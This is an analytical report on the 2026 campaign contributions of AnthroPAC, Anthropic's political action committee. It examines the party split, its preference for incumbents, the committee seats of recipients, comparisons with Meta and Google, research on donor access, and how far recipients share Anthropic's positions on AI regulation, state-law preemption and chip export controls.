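Seven House Democrats lost their primaries, but none was on AnthroPAC's list. Five of them appear in the Clerk of the House's *Defeated in Primary Election* (2026), which runs to July 1. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, reports that the other two, Shri Thanedar and John Larson, lost in August.

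At least four of the Republicans lost:

| Candidate | Received from AnthroPAC | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Jon Husted (Ohio) | $2,500 | Sherrod Brown |
| Rep. Rob Wittman (Virginia) | $3,500 | Shannon Taylor |
| Rep. Richard Hudson (North Carolina) | $2,500 | Richard Ojeda |
| Rep. Brad Knott (North Carolina) | $1,000 | Paul Barringer |

Husted was one of six Republican senators who lost in November. *Voters were sick of incumbents* (Gioino, 2026) and Roll Call together name three others: Susan Collins of Maine, Darline Graham of South Carolina and Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi. AnthroPAC gave to none of them. Moody, who was also an appointed senator, probably won, because Gioino counted only two appointed senators among the losers, Husted and Graham.

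The House figure could rise. ABC News counts 37 House Republican incumbents who lost the general election, and AnthroPAC supported others in competitive seats, including Barrett and Nunn. Baumgartner, whom it also supported, won reelection in Washington state.

Hudson's defeat was the most surprising of the four, because he chaired the NRCC and represented a district that leaned Republican by eight points. *The End of an Era* (2026), a post on Electoral-Vote.com, explains that the parties choose people with safe seats for this job so they can spend their time raising money for others. AnthroPAC's $2,500 is therefore better understood as support for a party leader than as help for a candidate in trouble.

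### Electing people or keeping relationships

AnthroPAC gave money to 81 people. More than a quarter of it went to senators who were not on the ballot that year, and House members from the most competitive districts received the smallest average amounts. This looks much more like an effort to maintain relationships with officeholders than to change who holds office.

The contributions to party committees fit this reading less well, since those committees spend heavily on close races. But AnthroPAC gave $15,000 each to the House Republicans' committee and the House Democrats' committee, which work against each other. The money could help individual candidates, but it did little to favor either party in the contest for the House. It did give AnthroPAC a connection to whichever party won.

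AnthroPAC's choices may reflect what a corporate PAC can accomplish as much as any lack of interest in who wins. Senate campaigns in competitive states cost tens of millions of dollars, so even the legal maximum from AnthroPAC would have made little difference to Husted or Brown. A small corporate PAC that gave only to candidates in close races would probably change no results and would miss the chance to build ties elsewhere. A company that wants to change an election can do far more through groups that are allowed to spend unlimited sums.

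A preference for incumbents is also consistent with an interest in AI policy. Only sitting members can vote on a federal AI bill now, and they have records that a PAC can examine. A PAC that wanted to reward good work on AI would also give mostly to incumbents, and it would have no reason to skip a senator whose next election was four years away. Judging whether AnthroPAC chose its incumbents for that reason requires looking at what they have done in Congress.

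The contributions remained fairly useful for maintaining relationships after the election. The four recipients known to have lost had received $9,500, less than 5 percent of the money given to candidates. The 18 senators who received money but weren't on the ballot have terms that run until at least January 2029.

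## How evenly the money was split between the parties

AnthroPAC split its money almost evenly between the parties. Republicans received 52.5 percent of what it gave to candidates, and Democrats received 47.5 percent. Including contributions to party committees and other PACs, the Republican share was between 49.9 and 53.6 percent, depending on who runs five small PACs. AnthroPAC's giving favored Democrats in the Senate and Republicans in the House. A nearly even overall split is not unusual for a technology company, because Meta's contributions to candidates were even more evenly divided.

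### Candidates

The 81 candidate entries on Transformer's tracker add up as follows.

| Group | Recipients | Total | Average | Share of the chamber's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Democrats | 15 | $49,500 | $3,300 | 56.9% |
| Senate Republicans | 14 | $37,500 | $2,679 | 43.1% |
| House Democrats | 23 | $44,750 | $1,946 | 40.2% |
| House Republicans | 29 | $66,500 | $2,293 | 59.8% |
| **All Democrats** | **38** | **$94,250** | **$2,480** | |
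| **All Republicans** | **43** | **$104,000** | **$2,419** | |

AnthroPAC supported five more Republicans than Democrats but gave the Republicans slightly less on average. The median was $2,500 for both parties. Fifteen Democrats and eleven Republicans received $3,500 or more, while all nine $1,000 contributions went to Republicans.

A PAC that gave every member of Congress the same amount would also have slightly favored Republicans. After the 2024 elections, they held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and 220 of the 435 House seats, or 51 percent of the total. AnthroPAC's 52.5 percent is close to that.

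The money was split less evenly within each chamber. Senate Democrats had 47 percent of the seats and received 57 percent of the money given to senators. Twelve of the 15 Democratic senators on the list received $3,500, compared with two of the 14 Republicans, and Risch received $7,500. House Republicans had 51 percent of the seats and received 60 percent of the money given to House members. Eight of them received $3,500, compared with three House Democrats.

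Senate Democrats received $12,000 more than Senate Republicans, and House Republicans received $21,750 more than House Democrats, so Republicans had a net lead of $9,750. Both differences could be side effects of AnthroPAC trying to reach members of particular committees, rather than signs of a party preference.

Two doubtful entries barely affect the split between the parties. If Risch actually received $3,500, the Republican share of the candidate money falls to 51.5 percent. If the Mike Rogers on the list is the Michigan Senate candidate, $2,500 moves from the House to the Senate, but the party totals stay the same.

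### Party committees and other PACs

AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to each of the four party campaign committees, so those contributions don't affect the balance between the parties. Which party received more of the remaining committee money depends on the type of contribution.

| Recipients | Democratic | Republican | Sponsor unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | $94,250 | $104,000 | – |
| Party campaign committees | $30,000 | $30,000 | – |
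| Caucus groups | $25,000 | $5,000 | – |
| Leadership PACs and a joint fundraising committee | – | $21,500 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$149,250** | **$160,500** | **$12,000** |

Five of the six caucus groups are Democratic, while every leadership PAC with an evident sponsor appears to be Republican. Excluding the party committees, AnthroPAC's contributions to committees total $25,000 for Democrats and $26,500 for Republicans. The Republican total includes $7,500 for two PACs, American Security and Alabama First, whose sponsors are probably Republicans.

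Which party received more depends on the remaining $12,000, which went to five PACs with unknown sponsors. If all five are Republican, Republicans received $172,500 of the $321,750, or 53.6 percent. If all five are Democratic, Democrats received $750 more than Republicans. Each of the five received at least $1,000, so Republicans received more if even one has a Republican sponsor.

One of the five, Americans Making Opportunities PAC, is probably Democratic, because its initials spell the surname of Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat. Counting the $3,500 it received as Democratic would lower the maximum Republican share to 52.5 percent.

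The possible duplicate entries could change the split about as much as the unknown sponsors could. If AnthroPAC paid Fongress PAC once instead of twice and gave Risch $3,500, the Republican total drops by $7,500 to $153,000, and the Republican share is between 48.7 and 52.5 percent. The safest conclusion is that neither party had a meaningful lead.

### Whether the balance shifted before the election

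Only the payments to committees have dates on the tracker. Their running totals were:

| Through (2026) | Democratic | Republican | Sponsor unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 29 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |
| July 7 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $2,500 |
| August 6 | $35,000 | $37,500 | $6,000 |
| August 25 | $35,000 | $44,500 | $9,500 |
| September 18 | $35,000 | $48,000 | $9,500 |
| September 25 | $55,000 | $56,500 | $10,500 |
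| September 30 | $55,000 | $56,500 | $12,000 |

AnthroPAC gave slightly more to Democrats at first. By mid-September, Republicans had received $13,000 more than Democrats, but a week later their lead had shrunk to $1,500, mainly because of a $15,000 contribution to the DCCC on September 25. AnthroPAC appears to have been working through a list of planned payments, and there is no sign that it shifted toward Democrats as the election approached.

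The undated contributions to candidates could follow a different pattern, and the post-election report could change the overall balance. AnthroPAC had $82,268 left on October 14, equal to a quarter of what it had spent by then. If it had given all of that to Democrats, their share of the total would have risen from 46 to 57 percent. Any payments between November 4 and November 23 would be especially informative, because by then it was clear that Democrats would control both chambers.

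### How Meta and other companies split their money

The Washington Examiner's report on AnthroPAC's launch compared the PAC to those of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Citation Needed, a publication by the researcher Molly White, lists Meta's giving by recipient up to October 14, 2026. AnthroPAC's reported totals end on the same date, so the two can be compared in some detail.

The list mixes payments under Meta's name with personal gifts from its executives. The figures below cover only the payments under Meta's name to candidates' own campaigns. Those payments should come from Meta's PAC, because the company isn't allowed to give to candidates. The figures leave out four campaigns with entries that don't look like PAC contributions, such as one of $25,200 and several that end in odd cents. Those entries may be refunds for advertising on Meta's platforms. The list omits many candidates'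 parties, so the party totals rely on public knowledge of which party each belongs to.

| Measure | AnthroPAC | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| First contributions of the cycle | Summer 2026 | January 2025 |
| Republican candidates | 43, receiving $104,000 | 54, receiving $137,500 |
| Democratic candidates | 38, receiving $94,250 | 37, receiving $135,000 |
| Republican share of the money | 52.5% | 50.5% |
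| Average per Republican | $2,419 | $2,546 |
| Average per Democrat | $2,480 | $3,649 |
| Republican share, Senate | 43.1% | 55.5% |
| Republican share, House | 59.8% | 47.5% |

Meta supported many more Republicans than Democrats but gave the Democrats more on average, so the party totals were $2,500 apart. In both the House and the Senate, it favored the opposite party from AnthroPAC. Two companies in the same industry reached nearly the same overall balance in different ways, which suggests that at least one of them was aiming for it.

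Of AnthroPAC's 81 recipients, 33 (18 Republicans and 15 Democrats) also received money from Meta's PAC in the same election cycle.

The comparison is rougher for the period when both PACs were active, because Citation Needed combines many of Meta's payments into one entry with a range of dates. Meta's individually dated payments to candidates between June 29 and October 14, 2026, total $27,500 for Republicans and $21,000 for Democrats, a 57–43 split. This is weak evidence that Meta leaned Republican late in the cycle, because these totals leave out so many payments.

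Meta's payments to party committees are harder to use because the list may be missing some of them. It shows $45,000 from Meta to the DSCC and nothing to the NRSC, its Republican counterpart, which is unlikely for a company that split its contributions to candidates so evenly between the parties.

Less information is available for the other companies. Google disclosed that on February 21, 2025, its PAC gave $10,000 to the campaign of Jason Smith, the Republican who chairs the House's tax-writing committee. On the same day it gave $10,000 to the campaign of Richard Neal, the committee's senior Democrat, and $5,000 to another PAC in Neal's honor. Giving to the chair and the chair's likely successor on the same day is a classic example of giving to both parties for access, but these contributions don't show how Google split its money overall.

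The Guardian's *Top US firms that backed Voting Rights Act donate to groups working* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft resumed donations to both Republican and Democratic political groups this cycle, after stopping or cutting them for the 2022 midterms. The groups include the Republican Attorneys General Association, which works on state elections, so these donations are separate from what the companies' PACs gave to federal candidates. They still suggest that all four companies want good relations with both parties.

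OpenAI is a poor comparison because it is unclear whether it has an employee-funded PAC, and the $37.6 million in political money that Citation Needed links to it is not money from such a PAC. Of that total, $25 million went to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. OpenAI executives also gave personally to members of Congress from both parties, including Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican.

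AnthroPAC split its money almost evenly between the parties, far more evenly than labor or energy PACs do, so it is not a strongly partisan PAC. contributions.fyi's *Who funds your member of Congress?* adds up PAC money to current members of Congress from 2021 to 2026. Democrats received 85 percent of the money from labor groups, and Republicans received 67 percent of the money from the energy sector.

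### What companies get from giving to both parties

One explanation for an even split is that donors give to gain access to legislators. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reviews earlier studies that found signs that donors expect access in return for money. Companies more exposed to regulation give more to incumbents. When a legislator loses a committee seat, companies regulated by that committee tend to reduce their contributions. Interest groups give more to legislators in powerful positions.

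A company that behaves this way will usually give to both parties, because both have members with some power over its business. It should also lean toward the majority, which chairs the committees and sets the agenda. AnthroPAC's giving fits that prediction in the House but not in the Senate. This may be because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so the minority there has more power to block them.

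It is harder to establish whether the money produces access. Groups tend to give to legislators who agree with them, and legislators like to meet groups that agree with them, so donors could get more meetings than other people even if their money had no effect.

Kalla and Broockman dealt with this problem with a randomized experiment in the summer of 2013. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. The experiment covered 191 House members of one party who had not cosponsored the bill. In each district, CREDO found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to meet with their representative's office.

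The researchers sorted the offices into 64 small groups of similar legislators, using factors such as ideology, seniority and environmental voting record, and picked one office at random from each group. CREDO emailed all the offices the same meeting request, except that it described the visitors as local campaign donors to the chosen offices and as local constituents to the others. If an office didn't reply, CREDO followed up once. The researchers then compared the seniority of the people the offices offered for the meetings.

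| Most senior person available | Offices told of donors (64) | Offices told of constituents (127) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 7.8% | 2.4% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or higher | 12.5% | 2.4% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 18.8% | 5.5% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 48.4% | 43.3% | 0.26 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the word "donors" had no effect. By that measure, the evidence of an effect is strong for meetings with senior staff and weaker for meetings with members. Mentioning donations made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but it more than tripled the chance of meeting someone senior.

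The percentages represent few people, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. Five members of Congress agreed to meet the donors and three agreed to meet the constituents, although the constituent group had twice as many offices.

The experiment applies only partly to AnthroPAC. CREDO's visitors were individual voters from the district, and CREDO didn't claim in its emails that they had given to the legislator it was contacting. AnthroPAC sends checks directly to campaigns on behalf of a company. Kalla and Broockman expected direct contributions to have at least as large an effect as the word "donors" in an email. But a leading AI company can probably get many meetings without contributing, so its contributions would add less access.

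*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a 2021 article in Political Research Quarterly, helps explain why. It argues that legislators need electoral support and useful information about policy, and give their limited time to people who can supply them. Anthropic has plenty of information about AI to offer, and its PAC adds a little electoral support. According to contributions.fyi, the typical House member took $898,300 from PACs and similar committees between 2021 and 2026, so $3,500 is about 0.4 percent of that.

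AnthroPAC is also small compared with established corporate PACs. The PAC ranked fiftieth on the FEC's *Top 50 Corporate PACs by Contributions to Candidates* gave $621,800 in 2025 alone, three times what AnthroPAC gave to candidates before the midterms.

A meeting also doesn't necessarily change policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the chemical bill during the experiment, the same share of each group, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman considered these numbers too small to show whether access led to influence. They also couldn't tell why the offices favored donors. Staff may have hoped for contributions or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue.

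In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that donors had better access to local governments. They ran a field experiment with public records requests in five states. However, local governments have a legal duty to answer records requests, whereas a congressional office can decline a meeting for any reason. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the results from Congress, but it is a reason not to assume that donors get special treatment everywhere.

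Kalla and Broockman also raise the possibility that a legislator may welcome a donor who has given only to other politicians, in the hope of receiving the next check. If so, a PAC doesn't have to give to everyone it wants to meet. AnthroPAC's contributions to 38 Democrats and 43 Republicans would show the rest of Congress that members of either party can expect support.

### A kept promise or ordinary practice

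AnthroPAC gave the two parties nearly equal amounts, which went beyond the promise of bipartisan giving that Bloomberg Government reported in April.

The even split was also deliberate. Anthropic employees' largest direct gifts to candidates, as listed by Transformer, went to Democrats. If AnthroPAC had followed those preferences, most of its money would have gone to Democrats too. Instead, whoever chose the recipients sent more than $100,000 of employees' contributions to Republicans.

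A commercial motive explains the even split just as well. Republicans ran Congress and the White House when AnthroPAC gave the money, and Democrats had a good chance of winning back at least one chamber. Any company with business before Congress had reason to support both parties. Meta also split its money almost equally between them, and a good share of it went to the same people AnthroPAC supported.

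A sincere interest in AI policy could lead to the same split, since a lasting federal law on AI would probably need votes from both parties. The totals therefore can't show whether AnthroPAC's backers value bipartisanship for its own sake, want votes for particular AI laws or only want access to lawmakers. Ordinary corporate practice is the simpler explanation, and it fits AnthroPAC's preference for safe incumbents well.

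AnthroPAC's giving during the next Congress will be a better test of whether it mainly seeks access or balance. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 and will choose the committee chairs. If access is the main goal, AnthroPAC's giving should shift toward Democrats, especially those who gain control of committees that matter to Anthropic. A PAC committed to balance would keep giving Republicans about half, even though they had lost much of their power.

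## Whether the recipients shape AI policy and share Anthropic's positions

AnthroPAC's recipients had considerable power over AI policy, but they didn't consistently share Anthropic's views on it. About three quarters of them sat on a committee that handles AI, only somewhat more than in Congress as a whole. The stronger evidence of their power is that 15 of the 22 people who led those committees received money, compared with about three if members had been picked at random. Recipients agreed with Anthropic most clearly on keeping advanced chips out of China, but they disagreed among themselves about whether a federal law should override state AI laws.

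### Who has power over AI policy

In the count below, a recipient has special power over AI policy if they meet either of two conditions:

- They sit on a committee for commerce, science, armed services, intelligence, foreign affairs or appropriations.
- They hold one of the top party posts: speaker, floor leader, whip, or chair of a party's conference or caucus.

A personal interest in AI doesn't count, and neither does a seat on any other committee.

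The table applies this rule to all 81 recipients, using the committee assignments of early 2025. Those assignments come from public knowledge and were not checked line by line against the official rosters, so a few House entries could be wrong or out of date. The table assumes the Mike Rogers on Transformer's list is the Alabama representative. An asterisk marks a committee's chair or its most senior Democrat.

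| Area | Senators | House members |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and science | Cantwell\*, Blunt Rochester, Budd, Luján, Moreno, Schatz, Sheehy | Energy and Commerce: Guthrie\*, Pallone\*, Balderson, Bilirakis, Carter, Fry, Houchin, Hudson, Menendez, Mullin, Obernolte, Pfluger, Ruiz. Science: Lofgren\*, Franklin, Harrigan, Obernolte |
| Armed services | Reed\*, Banks, Blumenthal, Budd, Cotton, Cramer, Kelly, Rounds, Rick Scott, Sheehy | Rogers\*, Smith\*, Davis, Gooden, Harrigan, Tran, Vasquez, Wittman |
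| Intelligence | Cotton\*, Warner\*, Budd, Heinrich, Kelly, Risch, Rounds | Crawford\*, Himes\*, Bera, LaHood |
| Foreign affairs | Risch\*, Coons, Hagerty, McCormick, Ricketts, Schatz, Rick Scott | Mast\*, Meeks\*, Baumgartner, Bera, Huizenga, Lieu |
| Appropriations | Murray\*, Coons, Hagerty, Heinrich, Reed, Rounds, Schatz | Aguilar, Cuellar, Franklin, Kaptur, Letlow, Reschenthaler |
| Top party post only | Schumer | Clark, Emmer, McClain |
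| None of these | Husted, Moody, Padilla, Schiff, Warnock | Barrett, Conaway, Gonzalez, Hern, Knott, Liccardo, McDonald Rivet, Moran, Nunn, Onder, Panetta, Yakym |

Sixty of the 81 recipients (74 percent) sat on at least one of these committees, and another four qualify through a party post alone.

A PAC with no interest in AI could easily have produced a similar result, because most members of Congress hold such a seat. Of the 29 senators who received AnthroPAC money, 23 (79 percent) had one, compared with 77 of all 100 senators. In the House, 37 of 52 recipients (71 percent) had one. The six House committees have roughly 290 seats, and many members hold two of them, so somewhat more than half of the House would qualify.

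### Which committees stand out

Counting the recipients on each committee is more informative. The table below adds Senate Banking, which is outside the rule but has jurisdiction over export controls. In June, Feith (2026) testified to the committee that it had a "rare legislative opportunity" to strengthen those controls.

| Senate committee | Members | Recipients | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 24 | 11 | 46% |
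| Intelligence | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Armed Services | 27 | 10 | 37% |
| Foreign Relations | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| Commerce | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| Appropriations | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| Whole Senate | 100 | 29 | 29% |

In the Senate, AnthroPAC favored members of the committees that deal with chips and national security. Commerce, which would handle most bills regulating AI developers, has slightly fewer recipients than expected by chance. But the numbers are small, and even the highest figure, for Banking, would occur by chance about once in 25 or 30 tries. One such result among six committees isn't very surprising.

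The House pattern is harder to attribute to chance. AnthroPAC gave to 13 of the 54 members of Energy and Commerce, about twice as many as expected from random selection, which would produce a count that high less than 1 percent of the time. The other five House committees have between four and eight recipients each, which is close to what chance would produce.

AnthroPAC's contributions to Energy and Commerce members also help explain why its House money leaned Republican. Republicans on the committee received $12,750 more than Democrats did, which is more than half of the Republican lead in AnthroPAC's House contributions.

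The Energy and Commerce Committee also handles health care, energy and telecommunications, so corporate PACs from many industries give to its members. A concentration of recipients there is consistent with an interest in AI regulation but doesn't prove that this interest motivated the contributions.

### Committee leaders from both parties

AnthroPAC gave to committee leaders much more often than to ordinary members. The rule covered 11 committees, each with a Republican chair and a senior Democrat, for a total of 22 leaders.

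| Committee | Republican chair | Received money | Senior Democrat | Received money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Ted Cruz | No | Maria Cantwell | Yes |
| Senate Armed Services | Roger Wicker | No | Jack Reed | Yes |
| Senate Intelligence | Tom Cotton | Yes | Mark Warner | Yes |
| Senate Foreign Relations | James Risch | Yes | Jeanne Shaheen | No |
| Senate Appropriations | Susan Collins | No | Patty Murray | Yes |
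| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie | Yes | Frank Pallone | Yes |
| House Science | Brian Babin | No | Zoe Lofgren | Yes |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers | Probably | Adam Smith | Yes |
| House Intelligence | Rick Crawford | Yes | Jim Himes | Yes |
| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast | Yes | Gregory Meeks | Yes |
| House Appropriations | Tom Cole | No | Rosa DeLauro | No |

On five committees, AnthroPAC gave to both leaders. Mast and Meeks got equal amounts, as did Cotton and Warner. Guthrie got more than Pallone, and Himes got twice as much as Crawford. These paired contributions resemble Google's same-day contributions to the two leaders of the House tax committee, so they are better evidence of ordinary access-seeking than of agreement with either member.

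The fifth pair, Rogers and Smith, counts only if the money went to the Alabama Rogers. If it went to the Michigan candidate, the number of committee leaders who received money falls to 14 of 22.

AnthroPAC gave to nine of the 11 senior Democrats but only six of the 11 Republican chairs, although Republicans controlled Congress at the time. A company that cared only about access to the people then in charge would have given to more Republicans than Democrats. Perhaps whoever chose the recipients expected Democrats to win, or found more Democrats sympathetic. Chance and retirements may also have contributed (Shaheen, for example, wasn't running again). Most of the Democrats in line to chair these committees in January have already received AnthroPAC money.

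Six of the 12 people in the top party posts also received money, including Cotton, who chairs the Senate Republican Conference. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, did not. CNBC quotes him as saying that overriding state AI laws will be "the foundation of anything we do".

The recipients also don't include Tim Scott or Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, or Cruz, who did more than any other senator to promote a moratorium on state AI laws. Some of them may have declined the money.

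Committee leaders attract money from every industry, so support for the people who led Congress's work on AI is a better sign of interest in the subject. Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young ran a bipartisan Senate group that published an AI policy roadmap in 2024. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu led a House task force on AI that reported later that year. AnthroPAC gave to all six except Young. Obernolte and Lieu had no committee chairmanship or top party post, yet each received $3,500, as much as Guthrie did.

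### What Anthropic wants from Congress

Anthropic's positions changed during the two years before the election, so it matters which version one compares the recipients with.

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (October 2025), the company's chief executive emphasized transparency and defended its support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. By June 2026, the company considered transparency inadequate. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for giving governments the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, and acknowledges that this goes beyond existing proposals in Congress.

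The details are in the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published the same month. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. They would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have several duties:

- Test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and publish the results.
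- Publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months.
- Report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days.
- Hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's risk report.
- Maintain anonymous channels for whistleblowers and not retaliate against them.

The framework is less definite about how the government should stop a dangerous model. It offers options from fines to bans on deployment, and suggests limits such as requiring the agency to go to court.

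Anthropic supports federal preemption of state AI laws only under certain conditions. It has long preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and Amodei repeated that in 2025. But Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government fails to. Under the stricter 2026 framework, Congress should override state law only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the specific safety functions it covers. States would keep authority over matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) contrasted this position with President Trump's call for a federal law that would supersede state rules.

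A lawmaker can therefore favor a national standard and still disagree with Anthropic about how strong the federal law must be and how many state laws it would displace.

The third position is the simplest. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to keep them from China. It supports three bills, described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and allow time for review before approving exports of sensitive chips to adversaries.
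- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips in order to detect smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

In September 2026, Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, because the group lobbied against all three policies. Anthropic gave something up by leaving, so its departure is better evidence of its priorities than a statement of support would be.

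### Why the 99–1 vote is no help

Every senator on AnthroPAC's list appears to have sided with Anthropic in the best-known congressional vote on AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill. All 29 senators on the list voted to remove it. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium, and Amodei later cited the vote.

Nearly every other senator also voted to remove the moratorium, including Cruz, who had championed it. A compromise had collapsed before the roll call and the provision was clearly going to fail, so its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against removal. A random selection of 29 senators would therefore have had a 71 percent chance of including only senators who voted in line with Anthropic's position.

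In May 2025, House Republicans passed the version of the bill that contained a ten-year moratorium, with almost all of them in favor and every voting Democrat against. That vote is poor evidence of anyone's opinion on AI, because the bill also covered taxes, Medicaid and border security. The AI bills that members sponsored are more useful, since sponsorship usually reflects a deliberate choice about AI itself.

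### Agreement on chips

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is probably the clearest ally on AnthroPAC's list. He introduced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write into law a ban on exporting the most capable chips to adversaries, according to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he got the act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill.

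Representative Mast introduced the House version. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan led the Chip Security Act in the House, and Cotton led it in the Senate. All four received money from AnthroPAC. In 2025, Amodei had named Cotton as a leader who shared Anthropic's view on chips.

These positions predate AnthroPAC's contributions, so the contributions did not create them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported in February that the AI OVERWATCH Act had cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January, despite opposition from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. AnthroPAC did not exist until April. Banks had also worked on an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. According to Lawfare, it passed the Senate but was left out of the final legislation. AnthroPAC may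 have been rewarding these lawmakers or trying to stay close to them.

Agreement with Anthropic on chips also does little to distinguish the recipients. Axios reported that all three bills left committee with substantial bipartisan support, so many lawmakers who received nothing from AnthroPAC held the same view. Warren worked with Banks on the Senate bill and met privately with Amodei, but she isn't among the recipients. Neither is Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed to attach the three bills to the defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott gave his approval on December 3.

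### Disagreement over state laws

Of the recipients, Guthrie least fits the idea that AnthroPAC supported people who agreed with Anthropic. As chair of Energy and Commerce, Guthrie oversaw the drafting of the ten-year moratorium that the company fought in 2025. Any federal law on AI developers would almost certainly have to pass through the same committee. Guthrie's power explains the contribution better than agreement on preemption does.

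AnthroPAC gave money to Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington state even though he had introduced a bill in September 2025 to suspend state AI laws.

Obernolte, a California Republican, has a more mixed record. He defended the moratorium in 2025 but has since written the most detailed federal safety bill by anyone on AnthroPAC's list, the FRONTIER Act. He introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees, where AnthroPAC supported Guthrie, Pallone and Lofgren.

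The FRONTIER Act has much in common with Anthropic's framework. The comparison below draws on the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

| Issue | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
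|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | The largest, by training compute and by revenue or research spending | Tiers based on the developer's size |
| Disclosure | Safety framework, system cards, regular risk reports | Model cards, risk-management frameworks, ongoing assessments |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluator who publishes a review | Independent audits |
| Incident reports | Required within 15 days | Required |
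| Whistleblowers | Anonymous channels and protection from retaliation | No channel for reporting violations, according to the critique |
| State laws | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk |

The last row matters most. The announcement limits the national standard to catastrophic risk, which is close to the narrow preemption Anthropic would accept. But Anthropic would accept it only in exchange for a law as strong as its own proposal, and the lack of a whistleblower channel suggests that the bill is weaker.

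Other supporters of AI safety laws had the same difficulty with the earlier draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative because it would override so many state laws. On July 21, when that draft was already public, Anthropic (2026) called its own framework the strongest proposal from any leading AI lab or policymaker. By that account, the draft didn't meet the company's condition for preemption.

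Of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors, AnthroPAC gave to the three Republicans (Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) but not the three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam). The bill itself doesn't explain this pattern, since a PAC that wanted to reward work on it would have had good reason to include Trahan, who led it with Obernolte. AnthroPAC may have thought the Democrats would support AI safeguards anyway, or it may have decided on its recipients before July.

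### Democrats and safeguards

Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, seems to hold a view on preemption close to Anthropic's. He told CNBC that there is "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", which leaves room for a federal law that replaces state rules with substantial federal ones.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington opposed the 2025 moratorium well before the lopsided vote and partnered on the amendment that removed it, so her vote, unlike Cruz's, reflects a known position. In 2024, she sponsored a bill to give the government's AI Safety Institute a firm legal basis. The standards would have been voluntary, which is weaker than what Anthropic now wants.

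Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut has gone further on testing. In 2025, he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in an evaluation program run by the Energy Department. Anthropic also wants a way to stop dangerous models, but it would rely more on independent evaluators and suggests safeguards against government overreach. AnthroPAC gave Blumenthal $3,500 and Hawley nothing.

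Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii is important to AI policy but isn't an obvious ally of Anthropic. He sits on three of the committees in the count (Commerce, Appropriations and Foreign Relations), more than most senators, and those seats would interest almost any technology company. His best-known AI bill, written with the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require labels on AI-generated content. It doesn't address the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's framework, and it neither supports nor contradicts the company's main positions.

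Some Republicans also favor safeguards. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Public First Action ran ads supporting Cotton and Ashley Moody of Florida as conservatives who back AI regulation. Anthropic helps fund the group, so the ads are better evidence of which lawmakers the company's allies considered friendly than of how Cotton and Moody would vote on a particular bill.

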